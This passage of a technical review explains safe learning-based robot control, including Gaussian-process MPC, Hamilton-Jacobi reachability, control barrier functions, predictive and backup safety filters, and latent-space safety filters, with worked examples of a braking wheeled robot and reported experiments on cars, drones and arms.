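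A robot that drives from gravel onto mud should adapt within seconds without forgetting what it learned on the gravel, because it may soon be back there. McKinnon and Schoellig addressed this problem on an off-road vehicle. According to Hewing and colleagues, their method learns a simpler linear model of how the vehicle responds to commands, with a particular focus on the conflict between fast adaptation and long-term learning.

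A race car that keeps too far from the edge of the track loses time on every lap, so racing makes the drawback of a large safety margin easy to see. Hewing and colleagues demonstrate Gaussian-process MPC on a full-size race car and on miniature radio-controlled cars. The full-size car's controller keeps selected data points from earlier laps, predicts the car's path and the uncertainty in that path, and tightens the track limits accordingly. In his thesis, Hewing reports significant performance improvements in the hardware experiments. The experiments are good evidence that a controller can learn and plan with uncertainty fast enough for a real car, but weaker evidence of safety, since the margins are heuristic according to the review.

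### Learning where a plan may end

A predictive controller with a learned model still needs a good terminal set. Rosolia and Borrelli's method, in the second of Hewing and colleagues' categories, builds one from the robot's own successful runs.

Suppose a robot drives the same course repeatedly and takes 20 seconds for a careful first lap. The controller stores every state from that lap, along with the time the robot took to finish from there. On the next lap, every plan must end in one of the stored states. The controller chooses the plan that minimizes the time needed to reach that state plus the stored time from there to the finish. If a one-second plan reaches a state that took 1.3 seconds to reach on the first lap, the robot saves 0.3 seconds.

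A plan can safely end in any stored state because the robot has already driven from each one to the finish without violating a constraint. If the model is exact, the controller can always repeat the previous lap, so no lap is slower than the one before it. Each lap also adds states where later plans can end.

The method is easiest to compute for linear dynamics, because a plan can end in any weighted average of the stored states. For nonlinear dynamics, the plan must end in one of the stored states itself, and choosing among thousands of separate points is a much harder optimisation problem. Rosolia and Borrelli applied the method to autonomous racing, and a later version allows for disturbances. A stored state stops being safe if somebody puts a chair in the way, so the method is better suited to a race track than to a kitchen.

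### Always keeping a way back

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, designed a method for a robot that must leave familiar states to learn. They assume that an engineer supplies a safe region and a backup controller that can keep the robot inside it indefinitely. For a self-driving car, this controller could keep the car near the centre of its lane at low speed.

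Instead of an average and a standard deviation, the method predicts a region that should contain the robot after each action. In several dimensions the region is an ellipsoid, and in one dimension it is an interval. If the nominal model is linear and the error $g$ depends only on position, the interval's half-width $r$ changes according to

$$r_{i+1}=|a|\,r_i+\beta\sigma+L\,r_i.$$

The number $a$ is the factor by which the nominal model and any feedback multiply a deviation. The Gaussian process's standard deviation at the centre of the interval is $\sigma$, and $\beta$ is the multiplier for its confidence bounds. The last term is there because the robot may be elsewhere in the interval, and $L$ limits how quickly $g$ can change with position.

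If $\beta\sigma$ is 1 cm, $L$ is 0.2 and nothing corrects deviations ($a=1$), the half-widths after steps one to five are 1, 2.2, 3.6, 5.4 and 7.4 cm. With feedback that halves deviations ($a=0.5$), they are 1, 1.7, 2.2, 2.5 and 2.8 cm. The method adds widths instead of variances, so errors at different steps don't have to be independent.

At every step, the controller looks for a plan whose predicted regions all satisfy the constraints and whose last region lies entirely inside the safe region. If it finds one, the robot carries out the first action. Otherwise, the robot stays safe by continuing with the previous plan, which still leads back to the safe region, where the backup controller takes over.

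A plan to return to a safe state can be much shorter than the plan a task requires. A car needs only a brief plan to return to the centre of its lane, but it has to plan further ahead to take a bend well. Koller and colleagues let the controller make a second, longer plan for the task using any model, as long as both plans begin with the same action or actions. The robot can then work on its task while keeping a plan to return to safety.

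They proved that, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, a robot starting in the safe region obeys the constraints at every step, forever. This probability covers the whole run, not each step separately. The proof makes the same kind of assumptions about smoothness and $\beta$ as SafeOpt's. It also assumes that the dynamics contain no random disturbance, so the theorem doesn't cover somebody bumping into the robot.

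Koller and colleagues tested the method on a simulated half-metre pendulum that a weak motor had to keep upright. The nominal model underestimated the mass and left out friction, and learning began with 25 data points from the safe region. With one-step plans, most of the data collected came from close to upright. Four-step plans gave the best balance between exploring and returning to the safe region. With five-step plans, the controller became too cautious because the predicted region grew too large by the end of the plan. Koller and colleagues used $\beta=2$ because the value from the theorem can be too conservative, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to their experiment.

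### Where the theory is still weak

Most controllers for real robots predict uncertainty much more roughly. A common shortcut is to treat the predicted state as normally distributed at every step, although the true distribution usually stops being normal after the first one. Suppose a wheeled robot has a 10% chance of hitting ice and sliding 50 cm too far, and otherwise does not slide. The average slide is 5 cm and the standard deviation is 15 cm, so a safety margin set two standard deviations above the average is 35 cm. The robot overshoots this margin in 10% of cases, rather than the 2.3% that a normal distribution would imply, even though the controller had the right average and standard deviation.

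Assuming that errors are independent can be just as misleading. If a Gaussian process overestimates the robot's grip at one step, it will probably overestimate it at the next, since the two states are almost the same. In the 25-step example, errors of 1 cm that all point the same way add up to 25 cm, compared with 5 cm if they were independent, and the margin would have to be 50 cm instead of 10. Hewing found that established prediction methods, which neglect this correlation, can significantly underestimate uncertainty. The controller measures the robot's real position at every step and replans, but this helps only while the robot still has room to stop.

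A normal distribution allows disturbances of any size, so one may eventually put the robot in a state from which no plan meets the tightened limits. Controllers can also correct too strongly for states that are unlikely but permitted. In a simple example from Hewing, the state has to stay below a limit with a probability of 84%. A standard controller, which imposes this condition again from every newly measured state, satisfied it 94% of the time and had a worse objective value than necessary. Hewing's alternative checks the constraints on a predicted state that new measurements don't reset, and uses the measurements only in the objective. This restores recursive feasibility and removes the unnecessary caution in the example, but the theory covers only linear systems.

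Computation limits all these methods because the work grows steeply with the amount of data. Fitting a Gaussian process to $n$ data points takes on the order of $n^3$ operations, or 8 billion for 2,000 points. Many approximations summarise the data with a smaller number $m$ of representative points, which reduces this to about $nm^2$, or 5 million operations when $m$ is 50.

These approximations save time but can compromise the safety margin. Scampicchio and colleagues report that one of the simplest can be overconfident, whereas training on a random subset of the data may overestimate the uncertainty. They say that the version most popular in practice is difficult to assess rigorously. Some controllers save even more time by ignoring the uncertainty and planning with only the average prediction, so their Gaussian process provides no safety margin. *A Tutorial on Gaussian Process Learning-based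 Model Predictive Control* (Wang and Zhang, 2024) separates these mean-only controllers from those that take uncertainty into account.

Scampicchio and colleagues consider Gaussian-process MPC clearly effective in practice but say that many theoretical questions remain open. They collect many approximations and error bounds that control researchers have yet to use. Their main analysis assumes that the robot can measure its whole state without noise, which is even stricter than Brunke and colleagues' assumption.

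Koller and colleagues' guarantee avoids several of these approximations, but it depends on the safe region and backup controller that the engineer supplies. For the wheeled robot, a stopping-distance formula defines the safe region, and the backup controller applies full braking. Koller and colleagues say such a pair is difficult to find for general dynamics.

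## Safe sets and safety filters

Control theorists have several methods for computing the safe region and backup controller that Koller and colleagues left the engineer to provide. With both, a designer can correct the actions of any policy, including a neural network that nobody can analyse.

### Failed, or bound to fail

Suppose the wheeled robot's only rule is not to hit the wall. Its failure set then contains the states in which the distance $d$ is below zero. (A negative distance stands for a collision, and its size shows how much further the robot would have rolled if the wall had not been there.)

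A robot that brakes from speed $v$ with a constant deceleration $a$ stops after $v/a$ seconds. Its average speed during that time is $v/2$, so its stopping distance is

$$\frac{v}{2}\cdot\frac{v}{a}=\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

With $a=0.5$ m/s² this comes to $v^2$ metres, or 1 metre from a speed of 1 m/s. A robot 0.8 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 1 m/s hasn't touched anything yet, but even with full braking it will hit the wall at about 0.45 m/s. This state belongs to the *unsafe set*, also called the *backward reachable tube*, which contains all states from which the robot can no longer avoid failure, including the failure set itself. The remaining states, with $d\ge v^2/(2a)$, form a *safe set*, because from each one some sequence of actions keeps the robot out of the failure set for ever.

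A set of states is *forward invariant* under a policy if a robot that starts in the set and follows the policy never leaves it. The set is *control invariant* if at least one policy within the robot's actuator limits makes it forward invariant. Full braking keeps the wheeled robot inside $d\ge v^2$, because its stopping distance shrinks as fast as its distance to the wall. The larger set $d\ge 0$ is not control invariant, because a robot 0.8 metres from the wall and approaching it at 1 m/s cannot stop in time.

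Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) stress in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that a safe set depends on the controller. If the backup controller brakes at only 0.25 m/s², its safe set is $d\ge 2v^2$, and a robot moving at 1 m/s must stay at least 2 metres away. The *viability kernel* is the largest safe set that any permitted controller can achieve.

A *safety filter* uses a safe set to check the task policy, which is called the *nominal policy* in this role. The filter's monitor checks whether each proposed action would keep the robot in the safe set, and its intervention changes the action if it would not. Some filters switch to a backup controller, while others change the proposed action as little as possible. The safety analysis does not depend on how the nominal policy works, so engineers can retrain or replace it without repeating the analysis.

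The nominal policy can be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 in May 2016, during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A safety filter called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

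### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

For the wheeled robot, a formula from school physics gives the safe set. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes it for robots that have no such formula, from a dynamics model and a failure set. The designer supplies a function $\ell(s)$ that is negative in the failure set and otherwise measures the margin in state $s$. Here $\ell$ is simply the distance $d$. The method then looks for a function $V$ that satisfies

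$$V(s)=\min\Big\{\ell(s),\;\max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

$V(s)$ is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it starts in $s$ and always takes the best action. States with $V\ge 0$ make up the largest safe set, and states with $V<0$ make up the unsafe set.

To find $V$, a computer starts with $V=\ell$ and applies the right-hand side repeatedly at every point of a grid of states. Each pass extends the prediction by one time step. For the robot at 0.8 metres and 1 m/s, with 0.1-second time steps, the first pass lowers the value from 0.8 to 0.7025. The value first turns negative on the twelfth pass, because the collision is about 1.1 seconds away. After twenty passes it settles at −0.2, so the robot is 20 cm short of the room it needs to stop. At 1.5 metres and the same speed, $V$ is 0.5.

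The filter allows any action from the nominal policy while $V$ is positive. When $V$ reaches zero at the boundary, the filter switches to the action that maximises $V$, which here is full braking.

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, allow for model errors by treating the problem as a game in which the controller picks the action that maximizes $V$ and an imaginary opponent picks the disturbance that minimizes it. For example, if a slippery floor could reduce the robot's deceleration by up to 0.1 m/s², the opponent always chooses the full reduction, so the robot needs 1.25 metres instead of 1 metre to stop from 1 m/s.

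The grid is the main drawback because, as with SafeOpt, its size grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A six-joint arm has 12 dimensions, a position and a speed for each joint, so at 100 points per dimension it would need $10^{24}$ points. Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, note that updating safe sets as a robot learns had been practical only for systems with about two dimensions. They made updates at least ten times faster by splitting the system into parts, starting from the previous solution and adapting the grid. This was enough for a simulated ten-dimensional quadcopter flying in wind. But splitting works best when the parts hardly affect each other, and an arm's joints affect each other strongly.

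### Control barrier functions

A filter that switches at the boundary gives no sign of trouble until it brakes as hard as it can. A *control barrier function* (CBF) makes the intervention gradual by limiting how fast the robot may use up its margin. The function, $h$, is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the wheeled robot, a suitable choice is

$$h=d-\frac{v^2}{2a}=d-v^2,$$

and the filter requires

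$$\dot h\ge-\alpha h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes. With $\alpha=1$, a robot that has half a metre of margin may lose it at no more than half a metre per second. As the margin shrinks, so does the permitted rate of loss, and $h$ never falls below zero. The air-hockey controller described earlier, which slowed the mallet as it neared the edge of the table, worked on the same principle.

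Since $d$ falls at rate $v$ and $v$ falls at rate $b$, the rate of change is $\dot h=-v+2vb$. At 1.5 metres and 1 m/s, $h$ is 0.5 and the condition becomes $-1+2b\ge-0.5$. The robot must therefore brake at 0.25 m/s² or more, even though it could continue at 1 m/s for another half metre and still stop in time.

*Singular Perturbations for Control Systems Safety* (Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano, 2026) gives the general definition of a CBF $h$. In every state of the safe set, at least one permitted action must satisfy the condition, and $\alpha h$ may be replaced by any function $\alpha(h)$ that is zero at zero and grows without limit. Any sufficiently smooth policy that always satisfies the condition then keeps the safe set invariant.

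Among the actions that satisfy it, the filter picks the one closest to the nominal action $u_{\text{nom}}$:

$$\min_{u\in U}\;\|u-u_{\text{nom}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)^{\top}f(x,u)\ge-\alpha\big(h(x)\big).$$

Here $f$ gives the rate of change of the state instead of the next state. If the action enters $f$ linearly, as braking does, this is a *quadratic program*, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. For the wheeled robot it reads

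$$\min_{0\le b\le0.5}\;(b-b_{\text{nom}})^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad -v+2vb\ge-\alpha(d-v^2).$$

At 1.5 metres, the filter changes nothing if the nominal policy already brakes at 0.3 m/s². If the policy proposes no braking, the filter applies 0.25 m/s².

The number $\alpha$ sets how early the filter acts. For a robot moving at 1 m/s, the filter first intervenes 2 metres from the wall if $\alpha=1$, but only 1.2 metres away if $\alpha=5$. Finding $h$ is harder, because there is no general method for robots with complicated dynamics and limited actuators.

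### Predictive safety filters

A designer who has neither a grid of values nor a barrier function can let the robot look for a way to stop while it is moving. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems*, use MPC for this. Their filter accepts a proposed action only if it can find a plan that begins with that action, obeys all the constraints and ends in a known safe set. The planning problem has the same constraints as ordinary MPC, but its objective is just to keep the first action close to the proposed one,

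$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\|u_{\text{nom}}-u_0\|^2.$$

Suppose the wheeled robot is 1.5 metres from the wall, moving at 1 m/s, and the nominal policy outputs no braking for the next tenth of a second. The robot would then be at 1.4 metres and could still stop with 40 cm to spare, so the filter accepts the action. At 1.05 metres, coasting for another step would leave the robot too close to stop in time, so the filter applies the gentlest braking that still leaves a stopping plan, about 0.25 m/s².

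The filter tests only the robot's current state instead of computing the whole safe set. This avoids the grid but requires solving an optimisation problem at every step. Wabersich and Zeilinger tested it on a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor with 12 state dimensions. They also allowed for a model learned from data, by tightening the constraints and restricting plans to states and actions where the model's uncertainty is low. The designer chooses the probability with which the robot must satisfy the constraints over the whole run.

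When the optimiser finds no valid plan, the robot can continue with the previous one, as in Koller and colleagues' method. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) uses this rule for linear systems.

A car can obey every constraint while weaving from one side of its lane to the other. To prevent this, *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) adds a condition to the planning problem that keeps the plan's total predicted deviation from a target under a bound that falls over time. The paper illustrates the method with a driver-assistance system.

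The table compares the three constructions when the wheeled robot reaches each distance at 1 m/s and the nominal policy proposes no braking. It assumes the first two filters check continuously and the predictive filter checks every tenth of a second.

| Distance to wall | Switching at $V=0$ | CBF, $\alpha=1$ | Predictive filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 m | 0 | 0.25 m/s² | 0 |
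| 1.25 m | 0 | 0.375 m/s² | 0 |
| 1.05 m | 0 | 0.475 m/s² | 0.25 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0.5 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² |

The CBF rarely uses the values at the bottom of its column, because the robot has already slowed down by then. If the nominal policy never brakes, the CBF's braking increases from 2 metres onward and peaks at about 0.37 m/s².

Abrupt interventions can also cause harm. Suppose the arm with the cup is moving at 1 m/s and a filter stops it in 0.3 seconds to protect the seated person. The deceleration is about 3.3 m/s², and an upright cup with water 1 cm below the rim spills at 2.5 m/s². The stop protects the person but breaks the rule about the laptop, so the designer has to include both rules when choosing a backup.

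### How often a filter needs to intervene

Many current filters derive the safe set from a backup policy, such as braking or pulling over. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three such filters by the states in which each leaves the nominal action unchanged.

*Backup CBF* predicts the path the robot would follow if it started its backup manoeuvre now. It uses the smallest safety margin along that path as the barrier function and solves a quadratic program. *Model predictive shielding* predicts one time step under the nominal policy, followed by the backup. If this path is safe, the nominal policy continues; otherwise, the backup takes over completely. *Gatekeeper* makes the same prediction for many switching times and searches for the longest period under the nominal policy that still ends in a safe backup.

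Kim and colleagues tested the filters on a simulated robot in a narrow corridor with a recess in one side. An obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly passes through at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed, so the robot has to take shelter in the recess before heading to its goal. In a second test, a car drives along a clear highway lane. Its backup is to move to another empty lane, but a vehicle occupies the lane in between. The percentages are the share of time in which the filter did not override the nominal policy.

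| Filter | Corridor | Reached the goal in the corridor | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | 28.8% | no | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 67.5% |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 100% |

On the highway, the car could safely have stayed in its lane, but backup CBF and model predictive shielding made it change lanes because they check whether the backup manoeuvre would work now or one step from now. Gatekeeper calculated that the car could drive straight on for several seconds and change lanes later. In the corridor, backup CBF and model predictive shielding kept sending the robot back to the recess.

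Gatekeeper can never intervene more often than model predictive shielding from the same state, since it also tries the one-step switch. The size of the difference is less certain, because the percentages are averages over five simulated trials per scenario and Panagou, who co-wrote the review, helped to develop gatekeeper. Searching many switching times took about 11 milliseconds per decision in the corridor, compared with 1.3 for model predictive shielding, but a parallel version removed this difference. Gatekeeper also has to predict other traffic further ahead. It approved an average of 6 seconds of nominal driving at a time, and a driver in the next lane can change course much faster.

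### A quadrotor, a race car and an arm beside a person

Fisac and colleagues put a Hamilton-Jacobi filter on a real quadrotor that was learning to follow a vertical path close to the ground. The initial policy contained no useful information about the task. The filter's model treated the drone as a single moving point, and a Gaussian process estimated the model's error from flight data. The drone learned a suitable controller without crashing.

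They then turned on a fan, creating a disturbance the drone had not encountered before. A filter that relies on its old error bounds can then let the drone hit the ground. Their filter also compared new measurements with the predictions. When the two disagreed, it intervened early, and the drone withdrew from the disturbed region.

This works because every set $V\ge c$ with $c\ge 0$ is invariant if the model is right along its edge. The filter can therefore switch to a smaller safe set when confidence in the larger one falls. For the wheeled robot, $c=0.3$ would mean braking at 1.3 metres instead of 1 metre. The experiment is convincing evidence for the online check, though vertical flight is an easy case for the grid. Fisac and colleagues say they chose low-dimensional problems to avoid the computational difficulty.

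In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) tested a predictive filter on a 1:28-scale race car on a track 80 cm wide. The filter runs 80 times per second and plans 60 steps, or 0.75 seconds, ahead. Each plan has to end in a set of states near the centre of the track from which a simple controller can follow the centre line. In one test, a person drove with a joystick and deliberately failed to steer round corners or swerved toward the wall. The filter kept the car on the track, and while the person drove sensibly, the filter's commands stayed close to theirs.

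In another test, a neural network learned to race on a real track by imitating a predictive controller. In each round, the network drove, the controller labelled each state with the action it would have taken, and the network trained on the enlarged data set. During the first round, the network cut corners, and the filter had to intervene repeatedly to keep the car on the track. After a few rounds, there were almost no major interventions.

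These tests show that predictive filters are fast enough for aggressive driving, but they don't confirm the formal guarantee. Tearle and colleagues made the track limits and the terminal set soft constraints so that the optimiser would always return an answer. Their proof also covers only stretches of constant curvature, not the points where a straight meets a bend. They checked the terminal set by searching for violations from 1,000 random starting points and found none, which is reassuring but is not a proof.

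*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) presents a filter for a six-joint arm that works beside a person. The filter uses a strict form of speed and separation monitoring, in which the arm must have stopped completely before the person could reach it.

Every 0.2 seconds, a policy trained by reinforcement learning chooses new target angles for the joints. Every 4 milliseconds, the filter computes the next short piece of the arm's path, followed by an emergency stop along the same path. It encloses the arm's links in capsules (cylinders with rounded ends). It also uses capsules to enclose everywhere the person's body could reach before the arm stops, assuming that no human joint moves faster than 2 m/s. If no arm capsule can meet a human capsule, the arm carries out the next piece. Otherwise, it carries out the emergency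 stop that the filter approved in the previous check. Since the arm starts at rest and always has an approved stop available, it stays safe as long as the assumptions hold.

The emergency stop uses the full physical limits of the joints instead of the gentler limits for normal motion. At the published settings, a joint turning at full speed stops in roughly 0.23 seconds, during which a person's hand moving at 2 m/s covers about 45 cm. With the gentler limits, stopping would take about 1.1 seconds, and the arm would have to stop whenever somebody came within about 2.3 metres.

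Thumm and Althoff tested the filter in simulation with recorded human movement. With random goals, the arm hit the person in about 20% of runs without the filter. The filter prevented all such collisions, and the arm reached its goal in about 65% of runs with or without it. In about 10% of runs with the filter, the simulated person walked into the stopped arm, which counts as safe under this definition. The remaining 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the goal.

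In a harder task, the person stood in the arm's shortest path. Without the filter, the arm collided in almost every run during the first half of training and in about a quarter of runs later. It never learned to get around the person. With the filter, it learned to do so because collisions no longer ended its attempts early.

The proof assumes that sensors locate every human joint within a known error and that the arm follows its planned path exactly. The simulation satisfies these assumptions, but real hardware might not, so the absence of collisions is mainly a check that the software matches the proof. All the human movement came from a single recording of a person walking up to a table and using a wrench, with small random changes in position and timing.

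### What can go wrong

A filter can fail if its model of the robot is inaccurate. Suppose the wheeled robot's brakes have worn, so that it decelerates at 0.45 m/s² instead of 0.5. A filter that switches to full braking at 1 metre then lets the robot hit the wall at about 0.3 m/s, even though the model is off by only 10%. Designers can plan for the weakest plausible brakes, estimate the error from data, or check the model's predictions during operation, as Fisac and colleagues do.

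Engineers also simplify models on purpose, often by leaving out the short delay between a command and the motor's response. To account for this delay, Di Gregorio and colleagues add a safety margin $\eta$ to the barrier condition, so that $\dot h\ge-\alpha(h)+\eta$. They prove that a filter designed without modeling the motor can still keep the complete robot safe if the motor responds fast enough and starts close enough to its expected state. They tested the theory in simulations of a two-joint arm with motors and of a UR10e, a six-joint industrial arm.

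For the wheeled robot, a margin of 0.1 raises the required braking from 0.25 to 0.3 m/s² at 1.5 metres, and from 0.5 to 0.55 m/s² at 1 metre. The brakes cannot deliver 0.55 m/s², so the designer has to shrink the safe set before adding the margin.

Limited actuators can make a safety filter fail even when the model is perfect. Suppose the barrier function is the distance itself, $h=d$. Its rate of change is $-v$, which doesn't contain $b$, because braking changes the speed first and the distance only later. With $\alpha=1$ the condition becomes $v\le d$. At 0.8 metres and 1 m/s this is false, and no action can make it true at that moment, so the quadratic program has no solution. If the filter commands more braking than the robot has, clipping the command to the permitted range makes it feasible for the motors, but the robot still won't stop in time.

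Hamilton-Jacobi reachability avoids this problem because it considers only actions within the limits. Backup-based filters avoid it by starting from a manoeuvre that the robot can carry out, but a poor manoeuvre gives a small safe set.

Most of the mathematics assumes that a filter acts continuously, but a computer acts at intervals. If the switching filter checks every tenth of a second, it will let the robot continue at 1.05 metres from the wall because $V$ is still positive. By the next check, the robot can't avoid hitting the wall at about 0.22 m/s. Checking the state *after* the proposed action, as predictive filters do, removes this error. More frequent checks reduce it, since at 1 m/s the robot covers 10 cm in a tenth of a second but only 4 mm in Thumm and Althoff's 4 milliseconds.

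Because the computation takes time, Thumm and Althoff's filter works out the next step while the arm is carrying out the current one. Backup CBF checks its predicted path only at selected points, so it could miss a thin obstacle between two of them.

The usual answer to all these errors is a larger margin, which can make the robot too cautious to be useful. Fisac and colleagues explain that wide bounds on the model's error shrink the safe set and restrict learning, while bounds that are too narrow invalidate the guarantee. Data can narrow the bounds safely. Tearle and colleagues make their filter less restrictive with an accurate tyre model and a larger terminal set, and gatekeeper does so by considering later switches to the backup.

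Raising $\alpha$ is the easiest way to make a CBF less cautious, but it reduces the margin that protects the robot from model errors. If the wheeled robot's brakes are 20% weaker than the model assumes, it needs 1.25 metres to stop from 1 m/s. With $\alpha=1$, the filter first intervenes 75 cm before that point, but with $\alpha=5$ it first intervenes with 1.2 metres left, which is too late to stop.

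## Safety filters learned from data and camera images

The grid used to compute an exact safe set grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so the method works only for robots with few variables. The arm with the cup has too many to list, because the water can move in countless ways. Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate the safe set, starting either from known equations of motion or from camera images.

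### Learning the safety value

The reachability equation $V(s)=\min\{\ell(s),\max_a V(f(s,a))\}$ is hard to learn directly because it can have many solutions. Suppose the wheeled robot is stopped half a metre from the wall and stays there whatever action it takes. The equation becomes $V=\min\{0.5,V\}$, and every number up to 0.5 satisfies it. A grid computation reaches the right solution because it starts from $V=\ell$, but a network starts from random weights and may settle on a wrong one.

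In 2019, Fisac and colleagues solved this problem by adding a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s)+\gamma\min\Big\{\ell(s),\;\max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

For the robot standing still, 0.5 is now the only solution. *λ-Reachability* (2026) explains that, in general, the discounted equation is a *contraction*. Each full update shrinks the largest error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, so repeated updates lead to a single answer. Reinforcement learning can then train the network from experience by moving the value of the old state a little towards the right-hand side of the equation after each step. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version with an imaginary opponent who picks the worst disturbance.

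Discounting also changes the computed value, because margins from before a failure now count towards it. At 0.8 metres from the wall and 1 m/s, the robot is bound to crash, and the true value is −0.2. With 0.1-second steps and $\gamma=0.99$, the discounted value is about −0.13, which still has the right sign. With $\gamma=0.9$ it is about +0.28, so a filter would treat the robot as safe. This error disappears as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but learning slows down. The contraction guarantees that the estimation error halves within about 70 updates at $\gamma=0.99$ and within about 700 at 0.999. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a different discounted equation that preserves the boundary of the reachable set, and reports close agreement with exact solutions in numerical tests.

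DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2020, needs the equations of motion but no trial runs. It trains a neural network by sampling states at random, measuring how far the network is from satisfying the continuous-time reachability equation at those states, and adjusting the weights to reduce the mismatch.

Both approaches avoid the grid, but neither guarantees that the network's output is correct in a given state. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, notes that the reinforcement learning methods need many samples, and that a network can forget what it learned about some states while it trains on others. Both problems make it hard to guarantee safety when a robot must learn the value function on real hardware in a limited number of attempts.

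### Neural barrier functions and what a check can prove

A designer who can accept a smaller safe set may instead train a network to act as a control barrier function. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, survey this approach. A *certificate* is a function whose existence proves a property of the controller, such as safety. With the sign used here (they use the opposite one), the network $h$ must meet three conditions:

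- $h(x)\ge 0$ in every state where the robot may start;
- $h(x)<0$ in every state of the failure set;
- in every state, at least one permitted action gives $\dot h\ge-\alpha(h)$.

Training can penalise violations of each condition at sampled states. For the wheeled robot, suppose the network has learned $h=d-v^2/2$, which is negative wherever the robot has hit the wall. At half a metre and 1 m/s, $h$ is zero, so the third condition requires an action that stops $h$ from falling. Even full braking gives $\dot h=-v+vb=-0.5$, and the brakes would have to be twice as strong to keep $h$ from falling. The resulting penalty of 0.5 pushes the network's weights towards a smaller safe set.

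The conditions on $h$ provide the training signal, so nobody has to label its correct values. Many methods train a controller alongside $h$. Dawson and colleagues cite applications to walking robots, to a quadrotor flying through turbulence from propellers, and to groups of more than 1,000 robots that each choose their own actions.

The proof needs the conditions to hold in every state, but training checks them only at sampled states. If 10,000 new random states all pass a test, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of states fail. But the robot doesn't visit states at random, and a nominal policy that keeps steering the robot towards an obstacle may lead it to the few states where the network is wrong.

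Verification software can extend a check at test points to every state if it has a bound on how quickly the network's output can change. Suppose the slack in the third condition changes by at most 0.1 between any state and the nearest test point. If every test point has a slack of at least 0.1, the condition holds everywhere. However, test points that close together form a grid, and in the worst case their number again grows exponentially. Even a complete proof applies only to the dynamics and the failure set in the equations, so it cannot detect worn brakes on the real robot or a laptop missing from the failure set.

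### Moving the calculation into a world model

The methods above still need a person to define the state. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) removes that requirement with the *latent safety filter*, which applies reachability analysis to a world model's internal representation of images.

The world model has two parts. An encoder turns the camera images and the robot's joint or gripper readings into a list of numbers, the *latent state* $z$. A transition model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Both learn from recordings of the robot, including random movements and failures.

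Next, people label the images in which a failure is visible, such as sweets lying on the table. A small network, the failure classifier $\ell(z)$, learns to give safe images a positive score and failed ones a negative score. Its training minimises

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{safe}}\,\max\big(0,\;\delta-\ell(z)\big)+\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{failed}}\,\max\big(0,\;\delta+\ell(z)\big),$$

which reaches zero once every safe image scores at least $\delta$ and every failed image at most $-\delta$.

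The classifier defines only the failure set. A reinforcement learning algorithm finds the unsafe set by solving the discounted equation with $z$ in place of the state and the transition model in place of the dynamics. The algorithm tries actions in *imagined rollouts*, which are sequences of predictions inside the world model, so this stage causes no further accidents on the real robot. It also produces a backup policy without needing recovery demonstrations.

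While the robot is running, the filter encodes the current images and predicts the latent state that the nominal action would lead to. If that state's value is above a threshold, the robot takes the action; otherwise, the backup policy takes over. The threshold is zero in theory, but Nakamura and colleagues used 0.3 or 0.4 on the manipulation tasks because their values are only approximate.

### A car, three blocks and a bag of sweets

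The first test used a simulated car that drives at a constant 1 m/s and must steer round a circular obstacle. The car's state has only three variables, so the latent filter could be compared with an exact grid solution. The filter received only images and the car's heading, and its world model learned from 2,000 runs with random steering.

On this task the filter's monitor reached an F1 score of 0.984, with "safe" as the positive class. The score measures how well the sign of the learned value agrees with the grid solution across the car's states. It combines the share of "safe" classifications that are correct with the share of safe states that the monitor identifies. With "unsafe" as the positive class, the same results give about 0.95. These scores apply only to the car, not the robot arm, and don't measure how often the filter prevents accidents.

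The monitor misclassified 1.4% of the unsafe states as safe. A network trained on the car's true state misclassified 5%, although its overall F1 score was slightly higher, at 0.987. The backup policy kept the car safe when starting from 240 of 250 states in which safety was possible, compared with 246 for the network with the true state. On this easy problem with plenty of data, using images instead of the true state reduced performance very little.

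The second test used a simulated arm that lifts a green block from between two red ones. The arm may touch, push and tilt the red blocks but must not topple them, so a rule based on distance would forbid the task. In one recorded failure, the learned value turned negative at step 14, as the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected a problem only at step 28, when they had fallen.

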